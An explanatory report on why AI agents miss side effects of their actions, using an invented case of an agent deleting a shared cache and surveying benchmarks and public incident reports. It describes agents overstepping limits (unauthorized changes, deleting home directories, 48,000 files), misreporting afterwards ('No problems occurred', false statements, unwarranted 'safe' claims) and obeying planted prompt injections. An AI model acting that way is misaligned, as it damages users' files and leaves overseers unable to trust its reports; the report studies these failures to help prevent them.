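# Side effects that an AI agent's model of its environment leaves out

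## Agents, their models of the environment, and side effects

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, usually through software tools. Agents edit code, delete files, book travel, send email and update company records. Any of these actions can also have side effects, which are changes to things not mentioned in the task. An agent can warn its user about a side effect only if it represents that effect in some way. An unrepresented effect is a real effect that the agent's model of its environment leaves out. Even an entirely honest agent will omit such an effect from its report, and it may call the action safe.

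### How a language-model agent acts

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and, by itself, only produces text. The software developer Simon Willison collected rival definitions of "agent" for years before settling on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*).

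A developer gives the model descriptions of some tools, such as one that runs commands on a computer and one that sends email. To act, the model writes a tool call, a request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built on the business software ServiceNow, defines an action as this pair of a tool name and its parameter values, so deleting a particular folder is one action.

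Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, whose sequence of steps developers code in advance, from agents, which choose their steps as they run. An engineer can check every step of a workflow for side effects before the workflow goes live. With an agent, unless someone reviews each step it chooses, only the agent can do that check.

Coding agents, which read files and run commands on a user's machine, came into wide use only in early 2025. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate that puts annualized spending on AI coding applications at $34 billion by September 2026, compared with about $4.4 billion in 2025.

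### Where the agent's picture of its surroundings comes from

An agent's environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect, including files, databases, other programs, bills and people. Its environment model is its representation of the things in the environment, their states, and how actions change them. In a language-model agent, this representation is spread across what the language model learned in training and the text it is currently processing (its context), and need not be a separate map or database. An observer has to infer it from what the agent writes and does.

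An agent's model of its environment gets general facts about computers from training, such as that a delete command removes files and that a folder named "cache" usually holds copies that some program can rebuild. Training rarely covers which team at a particular company reads which folder.

Some of the local part of an agent's model comes from instructions, which include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any notes that people have written for the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads such notes files when it starts work, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. These instructions don't include dependencies that nobody wrote down.

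The rest of what an agent knows about its environment comes from tools. In the test environments of *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), tool descriptions and outputs are the agent's only sources of information about the environment. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, though *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the standard treats these marks as advisory. Even an accurate "destructive" mark shows only that the tool can destroy something, not who needs what it destroys.

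Tool outputs also leave gaps in an agent's model of its environment. Before acting, an agent often relies on surface signs. Anthropic describes agents that search a file system as they go and use file sizes, names and timestamps as hints about what a file is for. These hints are reasonable, and people use them too, but a name is weak evidence about who depends on a file. After the agent acts, it usually gets a success message, an error code or the record it asked for. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a response doesn't show what background processes do next. An agent can therefore receive a success message and have a model of the environment that is already out of date.

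An agent can also lose information about its environment during a long job. The language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness may replace the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that aggressive summarizing can drop a detail whose importance becomes clear only later.

### What counts as a side effect

In this report, a side effect is a change that an action causes but that was not part of the task. By this definition, side effects can be harmless or even welcome.

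The problem of side effects took its modern form in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but a room contains many such objects, and listing them all may not be feasible. *Social Impact*, a textbook section that builds on the paper, makes the same point about a delivery robot and defines a side effect as an unintended result of an agent's action.

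Amodei and colleagues attributed side effects to an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment and so implicitly gives no weight to the rest. This explanation fits a robot that predicts a vase will fall and has no reason to prevent it, but it doesn't fit a robot whose model omits the vase. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) instead emphasizes the agent's model. It defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and explains that they occur because any model of a complex setting is incomplete. It also distinguishes seeing an effect from recognizing it as a problem. For example, a robot may register the scratch it made on a wall without any representation that scratches are bad. Unrepresented effects are a more basic gap, because the model leaves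 out the scratch itself.

AI companies use the term even more broadly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists direct spending, sent emails, deleted files and expanded permissions as side effects. Some of these may be what the user wanted, as when the user asks the assistant to buy a ticket. Under the *Model Spec*, the user and the assistant therefore agree in advance on which side effects are acceptable, including how much time or money the assistant may spend.

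### Who bears the effects

Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. "If everyone likes a side effect," they wrote, "there's no need to avoid it." This is a good reason to sort side effects by who or what bears them. Five groups cover the cases that matter here, and a single action can affect several at once.

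*Shared resources* are things that several parties draw on, such as disk space or a pool of machines. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated workshop with a shared toolshed. An agent takes a tool, soon finishes with it, and carries it for the rest of its shift while others wait.

*Other users* are people who work in the same system as the person giving the instructions. In one office task from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent has to reply to a customer's email about an outage. The side effect is an unwanted comment that the agent adds to the linked internal ticket, where colleagues are handling the incident.

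*Downstream services* are systems that the agent never touched but that depend on something it changed. Gupta and colleagues describe an agent that assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. The employee now has more than three items, so an automatic rule lowers their clearance. Some of their equipment now requires a higher clearance than they have, so a second rule takes it away, but the agent sees only that its assignments succeeded.

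*Budgets* are limits on money, time or computing. OpenAI gives the smallest example, that just generating text can use up the user's time and money.

*People's beliefs and relations* change when an agent's action gives someone information. In another task from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asks to move a review meeting to 11 a.m., and the agent sends unrequested invitations to outside partners. Moving the meeting back is easy, but the partners have still read the invitations.

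### The shared-server case

The following case is invented, so that one set of facts can serve throughout.

Several teams at a company share a server whose disk is nearly full. A user on one team tells an agent to free 200 GB. The agent lists the largest folders and finds a cache folder of 240 GB. It searches that team's code repository for any use of the folder and finds none. The agent deletes the folder and reports "this was safe".

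Another team has a weekly job that reads the folder. The code for that job sits in the other team's repository, outside the agent's search. When the job next runs, it divides its work among 40 workers, which are programs running side by side. They used to read the one shared copy. Now each worker downloads all 240 GB again from cloud storage that the company pays for. At an assumed price of $0.09 per GB, the bill is

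240 GB × $0.09 per GB × 40 = $864.

The price is realistic. Security Boulevard's *AWS Data Transfer Costs* (2026) gives about $0.09 per GB for the first 10 TB that a customer sends from Amazon's cloud to the internet each month, and the 9,600 GB in this case fits within that band if the company sends little else. The downloads also delay customers' reports by six hours, and a manager blames the analyst responsible for the reports.

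All five groups appear here. The folder was a shared resource, the other team were fellow users of the server, the weekly job was a downstream service, the $864 came out of a budget, and the analyst's standing with colleagues and customers suffered. Yet the agent missed only one fact at the start, that the job used the folder. Because its environment model left out the job, the agent could not predict the downloads, the delay or the blame.

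The agent's own log would not have shown anything wrong either. The search found nothing, the deletion succeeded and the disk had room again. The damage began only when the job next ran, perhaps days after the report. A permissions check could also miss the problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts every change that an agent makes outside what the user authorized as collateral damage, which is a clear rule and easy to audit. But if the request to free space covered the cache folder, the agent made one change, with permission, and other programs did the downloading.

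### Three other failures

The sentence "this was safe" could have come at the end of quite different stories, and they call for different remedies.

In the shared-server case, the agent did not know that the other team's job would break. If it had known and still written the same sentence, it would have been lying, and training it to be truthful would address that.

Or suppose the agent had found the job, decided that a slow run was acceptable in exchange for a working disk, and deleted the folder. It would then have knowingly accepted a risk. People often do this, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that users may knowingly keep a system whose side effects they cannot avoid. One could dispute the trade, or the agent's right to make it for another team, but if the agent had disclosed the risk, it would not have given false assurance.

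An agent can also misdescribe its goals. It might delete the folder because the files recorded its earlier mistakes, but say it was freeing disk space. That would be deception about motive, and it could happen even if nobody else needed the folder. In the shared-server case, the stated goal was the real one. Saisubramanian and colleagues stress that side effects can arise even when an agent's objective matches what the user wants. Their example is a self-driving car in Boston, programmed not to hit obstacles, that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The car lacked the information that edging forward would scare the birds away, which its developers later added.

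The boundary with known risk is the least clear of these. The agent was working on a shared server, and a language model will have learned in training that shared servers have other users. It may have represented "someone else might use this" in a general way without representing any particular job. If so, the agent was careless as well as ignorant, since it had some reason not to use the word "safe". But it could not have worked out from that general idea whom to ask, what would break or how serious the damage would be.

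An agent with an incomplete model of its environment can still report honestly on what it checked. "I searched our repository and found no uses of this folder" would have been true, and it would have shown the user where the search stopped. To justify a broader claim, the agent would have to model at least which programs outside its repository read the folder and who relies on their output.

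## How an effect can be missing from an agent's model

The agent in the shared-server case couldn't predict the download bill because it didn't know about another team's weekly job. An agent's knowledge can have several kinds of gaps, and each kind needs its own remedy. Some notation helps to distinguish them and to work out how much to trust an honest claim that an action was safe.

### A map from the world to the agent's representation

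Call the true state of the world w. It includes every file, job, bill and belief, whether or not anyone is looking at it. Call the agent's representation of that state m. The map φ takes each true state to the representation that the agent has when the world is in that state:

m = φ(w)

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses such a map to define when a neural network contains a model of the world. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, w is the real living room and m is the robot's simplified state on a floor plan.

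An effect can be missing from an agent's model because the agent's representation of its environment discards information. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving agent trained in a simulator that had no ambulances. On a real road, the agent represents a state with an ambulance nearby the same way as a state without one, so it keeps driving in both.

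Now take two states that are alike except for one effect of the agent's action, which happens in w₁ and not in w₀. The effect is unrepresented when

w₁ ≠ w₀ but φ(w₁) = φ(w₀).

In the shared-server case, the other team's job in w₁ needs the deleted folder and will now download its contents 40 times. In w₀, the job keeps its own copy and will download nothing. The agent represents both worlds the same way, with the folder gone, no reference to it ever in the team's repository, and room on the disk.

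For a language-model agent, φ is an idealization, because the agent's representation is scattered. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists stored text, tools and the code that controls the agent, as well as training and context, among the places that hold parts of it. φ also changes with each tool output. Li and colleagues think a complete world model is unlikely to be found inside ChatGPT, and speculate that a general-purpose system has at most local models, which work in some situations and not others. The definition of an unrepresented effect still applies without a complete model, because it requires only two different states that look the same to the agent. Any agent with less memory than the world has many such pairs.

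An environment model also includes a forecast, which predicts the next representation from the current one and an action. Li and colleagues leave forecasts out of their definition, but a bad forecast can make an agent miss an effect as easily as a gap in φ can.

### Definitions and a taxonomy

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) narrows its authors' earlier definition of negative side effects to "undesired, unmodeled effects". It defines the probability of a negative side effect as a function of the agent's sequence of states and actions and the environment in which the agent actually operates. The agent plans with its own model and may not know this function at all.

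In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) define a side effect as any change in the real world, undesired or not, that results from carrying out a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. They emphasize the real world because a planning model may be inaccurate and fail to predict the change.

This definition is more useful here because it separates "side effect" from "unrepresented", so one can ask which side effects an agent missed. An agent that foresaw the $864 bill and deleted the folder anyway would have caused no negative side effect under the 2022 wording, because it had modeled the effect, but the company would owe the same money.

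Saisubramanian and colleagues also classify negative side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Values | Example | Shared-server case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A self-driving car that misses a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical | Costly, but not safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Repainting fixes a marked wall, but nothing restores a broken vase | The data comes back; the money and the six hours don't |
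| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A car can't avoid puddles if every route has them | Avoidable, by asking the other team first |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that pushes boxes dirties rugs often if rugs cover most of the floor | Likelier on shared servers than on private ones |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot scratches the wall in 20% of its slips | Deterministic: the job downloads whatever it can't find |
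| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | A robot can see a scratch that it made | Unobserved by the agent |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or doesn't | A dirty rug doesn't stop the box from arriving | Doesn't prevent the task: the disk has room |

Observability and exclusivity explain why the agent got no warning. Saisubramanian and colleagues tie observability to the agent's sensors and its representation of states, so an effect that φ discards is unobserved. On exclusivity, they note that a side effect is easier to identify when it stops the agent from finishing its task, but here deleting the folder finished the task.

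The taxonomy has no entry for delay, which matters a great deal on the server because the download bill comes days after the action. The 2022 paper calls a side effect "Markovian" if someone can observe it immediately after the action, and its methods address only side effects of this kind.

### Missing things, missing links and wrong predictions

In the first version of the case, the agent has no representation of the weekly job, so *the thing itself is missing*. Klassen and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in classical planning, where a model may lack the symbols to represent a side effect. In one of their examples, a robot truck leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner can try to avoid blocking them this way only if its model has symbols for oily ground.

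A language model usually knows about weekly jobs and shared caches in general, but not that this particular job exists. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failed runs and found that agents often changed something before they had the facts they needed. This accounted for 8 of 30 failures in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and 11 of 30 in AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps. These runs failed at the task itself, so the figures aren't rates of side effects, but the mechanism is the same. According to the paper, agents treat gathering information as optional when they are already confident. On the server, the agent could avoid this by looking further, for example by listing the machine's scheduled jobs.

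If the agent had listed them, it would have seen the weekly job, but perhaps nothing to show that the job read the folder. In that case, *the causal link is missing* from the agent's model. To find it, the agent would have to read the job's code or check which programs had recently opened the folder. The 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues has a similar example of a robot that pushes a box across a room. The designers include everything needed to move the box quickly but overlook what pushing it over a rug does to the rug.

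Or suppose that the agent had read the code and knew that the job would fetch the data again, but expected a single download that all the workers would share. Then *the prediction is wrong*. The agent would have expected a bill of

240 GB × $0.09 per GB = $21.60,

and might reasonably have called that negligible. The other $842.40 has no counterpart in its model, so by the definition above it is unrepresented, even though the agent did represent a bill.

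Predictions are especially likely to go wrong when the outcome depends on what others do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which several players give orders at once. An agent tried out its orders in a language model that served as a simulator, and the researchers then replayed those orders in the real game engine. When the language model wasn't given the other players' orders, it overestimated how well the agent's plans would work. When the agent considered more candidate orders, the predicted gain from the chosen order grew, but the real gain did not. This is to be expected when an agent picks the best-looking of many flawed forecasts, since that forecast is often the one with the largest error in its favor. The 40 workers on the server are like the other players, because the harm from the deletion depends on what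 they do next.

### Knowledge that the agent did not use

Now suppose the agent had all the information it needed. Its context includes the job's code, the number of workers and the address of the cloud storage, and the language model learned in training that cloud companies charge for data that leaves their network. If asked, the agent would explain data-transfer charges correctly, and it could calculate the $864. But nobody asks, and the agent deletes the folder without considering the charge.

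φ should describe the representation the agent uses, so the charge was unrepresented, although one could argue otherwise because the agent can produce it on request. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a good reason for excluding such knowledge. They imagine a network with two internal parts, one of which contains a world model while the output depends only on the other. The world model may be accurate, but it makes no difference to what the network does. Similarly, the agent's knowledge about transfer charges influenced neither the deletion nor the report, so it was not part of the model that the agent used.

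Unused knowledge still differs in practice from a missing thing, because a question may be enough to bring it out. A simple test is to ask the agent "who could this cost money, and how?" without giving it new facts. If it can now work out the bill, it had failed to use what it knew; if it can't, some thing, link or number was missing from its model. "What about data-transfer charges?" would be a poor test, because the question supplies the thought the agent lacked. In the original case, the job's code was outside the agent's search, so no general question would have revealed the job.

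Language models can fail to use knowledge they have. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't work as stated and that contain unnecessary numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. In the well-known example behind the title, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, and models often recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this kind of mistake in 54.8% of requests, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues kept requests that had fooled a model, so the results overstate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

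The researchers then re-examined replies in which a model had noticed the problem and complied anyway. When they asked four models about the underlying fact alone, without the task, more than 90% of those replies became correct. This is strong evidence that the models had the knowledge, but it covers only cases in which they had already noticed something wrong. An agent that never considered the charge is more like the models that missed the trap completely. The better evidence for those models comes from a general instruction to check whether the task was feasible. The instruction revealed nothing about the particular request, but it substantially raised scores on the full set for both models that received it.

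Such instructions may work less well than they appear to. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, for example by changing a couch that is too heavy to carry into a lamp. A model that understands the requirement should change its answer. All ten models tested behaved as if the requirement still applied in some trials, ranging from 12% to 39%, compared with about 10% for human raters. The researchers tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions did not change its accuracy where the requirement held, and it increased needless caution by about 5 percentage points where the requirement didn't hold. Similarly, telling an agent to consider effects on other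 teams might make it warn about every deletion, which would do little to help people decide which deletions to check.

The same paper shows that a model can give a piece of knowledge more or less weight. In seven open models, the fact that the car had to be at the car wash always pushed the answer toward driving, by a roughly constant amount at any distance. In six of them, the short distance outweighed this fact. So an agent may give some weight to a possible bill and still write the same report it would have written if it had ignored the bill.

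Agents also leave prediction tools unused. According to *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), many agents that could consult a simulator before acting tended not to, even when it would have improved their foresight. This tendency was stronger in larger and more capable models.

### Effects on what people know and believe

Some effects are hard to represent even for an agent with a perfect inventory of files and jobs. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, use the term "epistemic side effect" for a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not specify. Such a change can leave a person with a false belief, as when someone eats the cake you still expect to find in the fridge, or ignorant, as when someone changes your password. A true belief can also do harm, as in another of their examples,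 where an assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open, and he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

Klassen and colleagues count a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so a person's knowledge can change even when their beliefs don't. Before the deletion, an engineer on the other team knew that the folder held the job's data. Afterward, the engineer still believes this, but it is false. To represent this effect, the agent would need to represent the folder, the engineer's belief about it, and the fact that the belief is no longer true. The agent can list folders but mostly can't observe people's beliefs.

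The researchers tested how much this matters with a robot and a simulated person who use the same kitchen one after the other. The person can't see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot work. One version of the robot took the person's interests into account but assumed that the person could see everything. It knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign because it assumed the person would see the water anyway, and the person slipped and was hurt. In another test, it left a cupboard open, and the person found expired food there, ate it and got sick. In both tests, the person fared as badly as with a robot that ignored their interests. A robot that allowed for what the person could see, using one of several methods for discouraging side effects, walked around the sign and closed the cupboard. The researchers wrote the simulated person's behavior by hand, so the tests did not include the difficult task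 of working out what real people believe.

In the server example, the agent's report itself has an epistemic effect. A user who reads "this was safe" is likely to believe that nobody needed the folder, and so has less reason to ask around before the job next runs.

### How much the word "safe" is worth

If an agent honestly reports that a deletion was safe, how much should this lower the reader's estimate of the risk from harms missing from the agent's model?

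The agent computes its report from m, its representation of its surroundings. We can take m to include everything about the surroundings that influences the report. If a harm makes no difference to m, the agent therefore writes the same report whether or not the harm occurs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model "causally complete" when its value fully determines a network's output, and m is causally complete in this sense for the report.

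This doesn't yet settle what a reader should conclude. Harmful deletions might differ from harmless ones in other ways that the agent does represent, such as the size of the folder. So the argument needs a second premise: the harm is statistically independent of m, meaning that every representation is equally common among deletions with the harm and deletions without it. Then

P("safe" | harm) = Σ P("safe" | m) × P(m | harm)
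= Σ P("safe" | m) × P(m | no harm)
= P("safe" | no harm),

where the sums run over all the representations that the agent might have.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here it is P("safe" | harm) divided by P("safe" | no harm), which equals 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after reading the report are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a 5% risk is still 5%.

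Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 deletions cause a harm of this kind, and that the agent calls 80% of all deletions safe. Because it can't tell the harmful ones from the rest, it calls 40 of the 50 safe, along with 760 of the other 950. So 40 of the 800 deletions it calls safe are harmful, which is 5%, the same share as among all 1,000.

The argument applies even to an honest, careful agent. Training an agent to be truthful changes how it turns m into words but doesn't add the weekly job to m.

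The report can still be useful evidence about harms that the agent does represent. Suppose these harms have a 10% risk, which the agent's checks reduce to 1%, and the unrepresented harm has an independent 5% risk. The checks then reduce the overall chance of some harm from 14.5% to just under 6%. More checks of this kind can't bring it below 5%, because they don't reduce the risk of the unrepresented harm.

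### When something the agent represents gives a clue

The independence premise is often false. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built their method on the opposite assumption, that an agent's blind spots correlate with features it can observe. Their driving agent has no concept of an ambulance, but it can observe the size and color of vehicles. With feedback from an overseer who sees the real situation, it can learn that its usual action tends to be wrong near vehicles of a certain size, and it can then ask for help.

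Software agents have similar clues. Suppose that an agent has to run various cleanup commands, and that 20% of them are opaque, because they start programs whose code the agent can't read. Hidden harm follows 17% of the opaque commands and 2% of the readable ones, so the overall risk is

0.20 × 17% + 0.80 × 2% = 5%.

If the agent says "safe" only about readable commands, a command it calls safe has a 2% risk instead of 5%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.39, so the word is now informative. For an opaque command, the agent can warn that the risk is unusually high, although it can't name any possible effect. Researchers have developed logics of unawareness partly to make sense of this kind of belief, in which an agent suspects that it is overlooking something.

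The original shared-server agent also had a clue beyond the fact that the server was shared, since someone had evidently thought 240 GB of data worth keeping readily available. That gave the agent enough reason to add "other teams may use this folder, and I haven't checked".

An agent can also treat a sign of risk as a sign of safety. Suppose it is more likely to call a folder safe to delete if the folder is named "cache", because programs can usually rebuild caches. If shared caches are also the folders most likely to have hidden users, the agent might say "safe" about 90% of the harmful deletions and 80% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.125, so hearing "safe" would raise the reader's estimate of the risk from 5% to about 5.6%.

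An agent needs feedback to learn which clues go with harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a single unacceptable outcome proves that a situation contains a blind spot, but that the situation may still be unsafe after many acceptable outcomes, because another real state that looks the same to the agent may cause harm. They also rely on an overseer who can judge the agent's actions in the real world. On the shared server, the evidence of harm is a bill for another team's job, which arrives after the agent has finished. Unless someone traces the bill back to the deletion and tells the agent or its developers, the deletion will look to them like a success.

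## How often AI agents miss the effects of their actions

To count the effects an agent missed, a researcher needs a full record of what changed and some evidence of what the agent expected to change. Ordinary workplaces seldom have both. Some researchers therefore build test systems where they can log every change, and others collect public complaints from people whose agents did damage. Only the tests produce rates, and mostly for tasks designed to go wrong. Nobody knows how many tasks went well for each one that ended in a complaint, so the complaints can't show how often agents miss effects in real work.

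### Hidden rules in a business system

World of Workflows is the test most like the shared-server case. Gupta and colleagues built it on ServiceNow, which companies use to track staff accounts, equipment, support tickets and expenses. ServiceNow stores these records in database tables, and automatic rules change the tables in response to what users do. Business rules act at once, for example by setting one column according to others in the same table. Workflows have several steps and can change other tables. The test system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, and the agent can't read any of them.

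A small action can cause many changes. In one example from the paper, updating a support ticket produced 88 recorded changes in four tables, only one of which holds tickets.

The earlier example of the employee who loses equipment comes from this system. The agent can also break a company rule against giving anyone an item that requires more clearance than they have. Its first assignment triggers the drop in clearance, so its second assignment breaks the rule, although it would have been allowed before the first.

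The researchers gave agents 50 tasks of about 13 steps each. The tasks came from action sequences designed by experts, who had picked ten company rules and arranged the actions so that hidden workflows would lead to a violation. In one condition, the agent saw only the tool's response to each action. In the other, it also saw a log of every database change that followed, with the table, column, old value and new value. The workflows stayed hidden in both conditions.

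| Model | Finished, tool responses only | Finished with no rule broken, tool responses only | Finished, with logs | Finished with no rule broken, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

When Sonnet 4.5 saw only tool responses, it finished 16 of the 50 tasks and broke a rule in 14 of those 16. When it also saw the logs, it finished 29 and broke a rule in 14 of those, so the share of finished tasks with a broken rule fell from 88% to 48%. Because the logs were the only difference, this drop is good evidence that missing information caused many of the failures.

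Missing information didn't cause all of the failures. A log arrives after the action, which may be too late to prevent the first violation, but an agent could still repair the damage or report it. Gupta and colleagues found that agents generally did neither. The agents also lost track of users and tickets that had changed several times, even when every change was in their context. These failures are closer to cases where an agent has knowledge but doesn't use it. Full logs also aren't a simple remedy, since they roughly doubled the cost of a task for Sonnet 4.5, and companies often restrict access to them.

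In a second test, each model read one of 50 recorded sequences of actions and had to name the broken rule and the action that broke it. Four models got 4% to 6% right with only tool responses, and 24% to 42% with logs. In a separate comparison using sequences with a single violation, models got 10% to 20% right without logs and 70% to 80% with them. So a second agent that reviews the first one's tool responses would probably miss most of these violations too.

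*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of missing information more cleanly. It uses 100 pairs of office workflows, and both workflows in a pair end with the same action. The action is acceptable in one, but in the other an earlier step makes it break company policy, for example because a required approval is missing. A checker that saw only the policy and the final action caught 9% of the violations. A checker that also received the earlier steps and surrounding records, and first worked out the current state from them, caught 96% and cleared 94% of the harmless versions. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the first one failed more from a lack of information than a lack of ability. Reading the earlier steps wasn't enough by itself, since a rule-based check that did so without working out the state let 92% of the violations through. The main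 experiment tested programs that review agents' actions, so it doesn't measure how often the agents themselves miss violations.

### Predicting what an action will change

In another set of 67 tasks, Gupta and colleagues asked models to write down what they expected to happen, which the agents in the earlier tests never had to do. A model received a sequence of up to five actions, the layout of the relevant tables, descriptions of the tools, and some worked examples. It then had to list every database change the actions would cause.

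The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of distinct changes that were predicted, occurred, or both. If ten changes happen and a model predicts six, four of them correctly, it scores 4/12, or 33%. On average, GPT-5.1 scored 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 each scored 22%. No model ever predicted the complete set of changes when the sequence was a single action. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 erred mostly by predicting too few changes. For example, they might predict that creating a ticket adds a row to the ticket table but miss the entries that ServiceNow also writes to a table of performance measurements.

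Of these studies, this one measures unrepresented effects most directly, because it compares a model's forecast with what actually happened. However, it overstates how much harm models miss. A prediction counts only if it matches exactly, so a model that writes "0" where the database has "False" gets no credit. Many of the missed changes are also bookkeeping that nobody would want a warning about. But an agent in the middle of a task may foresee even less than the tested models did, because nobody is asking it to list the changes.

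The tests used models from 2025, and several generations have followed, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The gap between performance with and without logs may last longer, because a stronger model can make better guesses about hidden workflows but, without logs, still gets the same success message.

### Changes that the user did not authorize

SABENCH, the set of office tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, produced lower rates. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, for 2,211 runs in total. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent made at least one change that the user hadn't authorized. Among the runs that met the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%.

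These figures mostly measure overreach. Each agent received the complete initial state of the mailbox, calendar and ticket system, so it could see which meetings had outside guests and which emails had a linked ticket. An agent that comments on a ticket knows it is doing so, but wrongly treats the comment as part of the job. SABENCH would also give a clean score to the agent that deleted the shared cache.

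Ambiguous requests account for much of the total. In 45 tasks, the request fits more than one item, as when a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, and SABENCH counts any change it makes before asking as unauthorized. Agents made unauthorized changes in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% of runs on the rest. The ambiguous tasks also inflate the 12.8% figure, because they have no goal to check and SABENCH automatically counts every run on them as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change, which is the better estimate of how often an agent completes a task correctly but also does something extra.

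The models differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 25.9%, although both met the goal at least 85% of the time.

Agents were more likely to guess when they should have asked if the item they were changing was linked to others, but the links made little difference on unambiguous tasks. Across all tasks, the rate was 22.1% when the item belonged to something larger, such as a recurring meeting or an email thread, 21.0% when related items were in another tool, and 9.4% when the item stood alone. The paper also gives separate rates for ambiguous tasks. After subtracting those, the rate works out at between 7% and 9% whether or not the item had links. These agents could see the links from the start, so the result doesn't show how they would do if they had to discover them.

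### What users report

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

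Among the reports of harm or attack, 42% involved something outside the agent's project: system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14%, and secrets such as passwords in 13%. This matters because an agent usually knows the project folder better than the rest of the machine. One agent, trying to fix a missing header (a small file that other code relies on), removed the whole set of programs the user needed to build software. Another tried to delete a file named "~" but instead deleted the user's home directory, which that character stands for in a command. A human beginner might misunderstand the command in the same way.

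The study also recorded how the agent reacted, where the report made this clear. In 68% of these cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 21%, the agent recognized the damage and apologized, and in 11% it made false statements about what had happened.

An agent may carry on because its model leaves out the damage, or because it represents the change but doesn't treat it as damage, so the 68% doesn't measure the share of harms that agents failed to represent. Zhong and colleagues traced 76 of the 290 reports to an agent that pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive. Such an agent represents the deletion but treats it as the completed task. In 21 reports, the agent followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a file or web page, and it may have treated the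 resulting leak as a completed task.

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. The agent could recognize the damage afterward, but its apology doesn't establish what it had expected when it ran the command.

In some of the reports, the agent did lack information. In 28 of them, the harness had dropped the user's instructions from the agent's context when it shortened a long session. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because the model can no longer see the instructions. They concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command has done to the user's files, and they built YoloFS, a filesystem meant to show both of them those changes.

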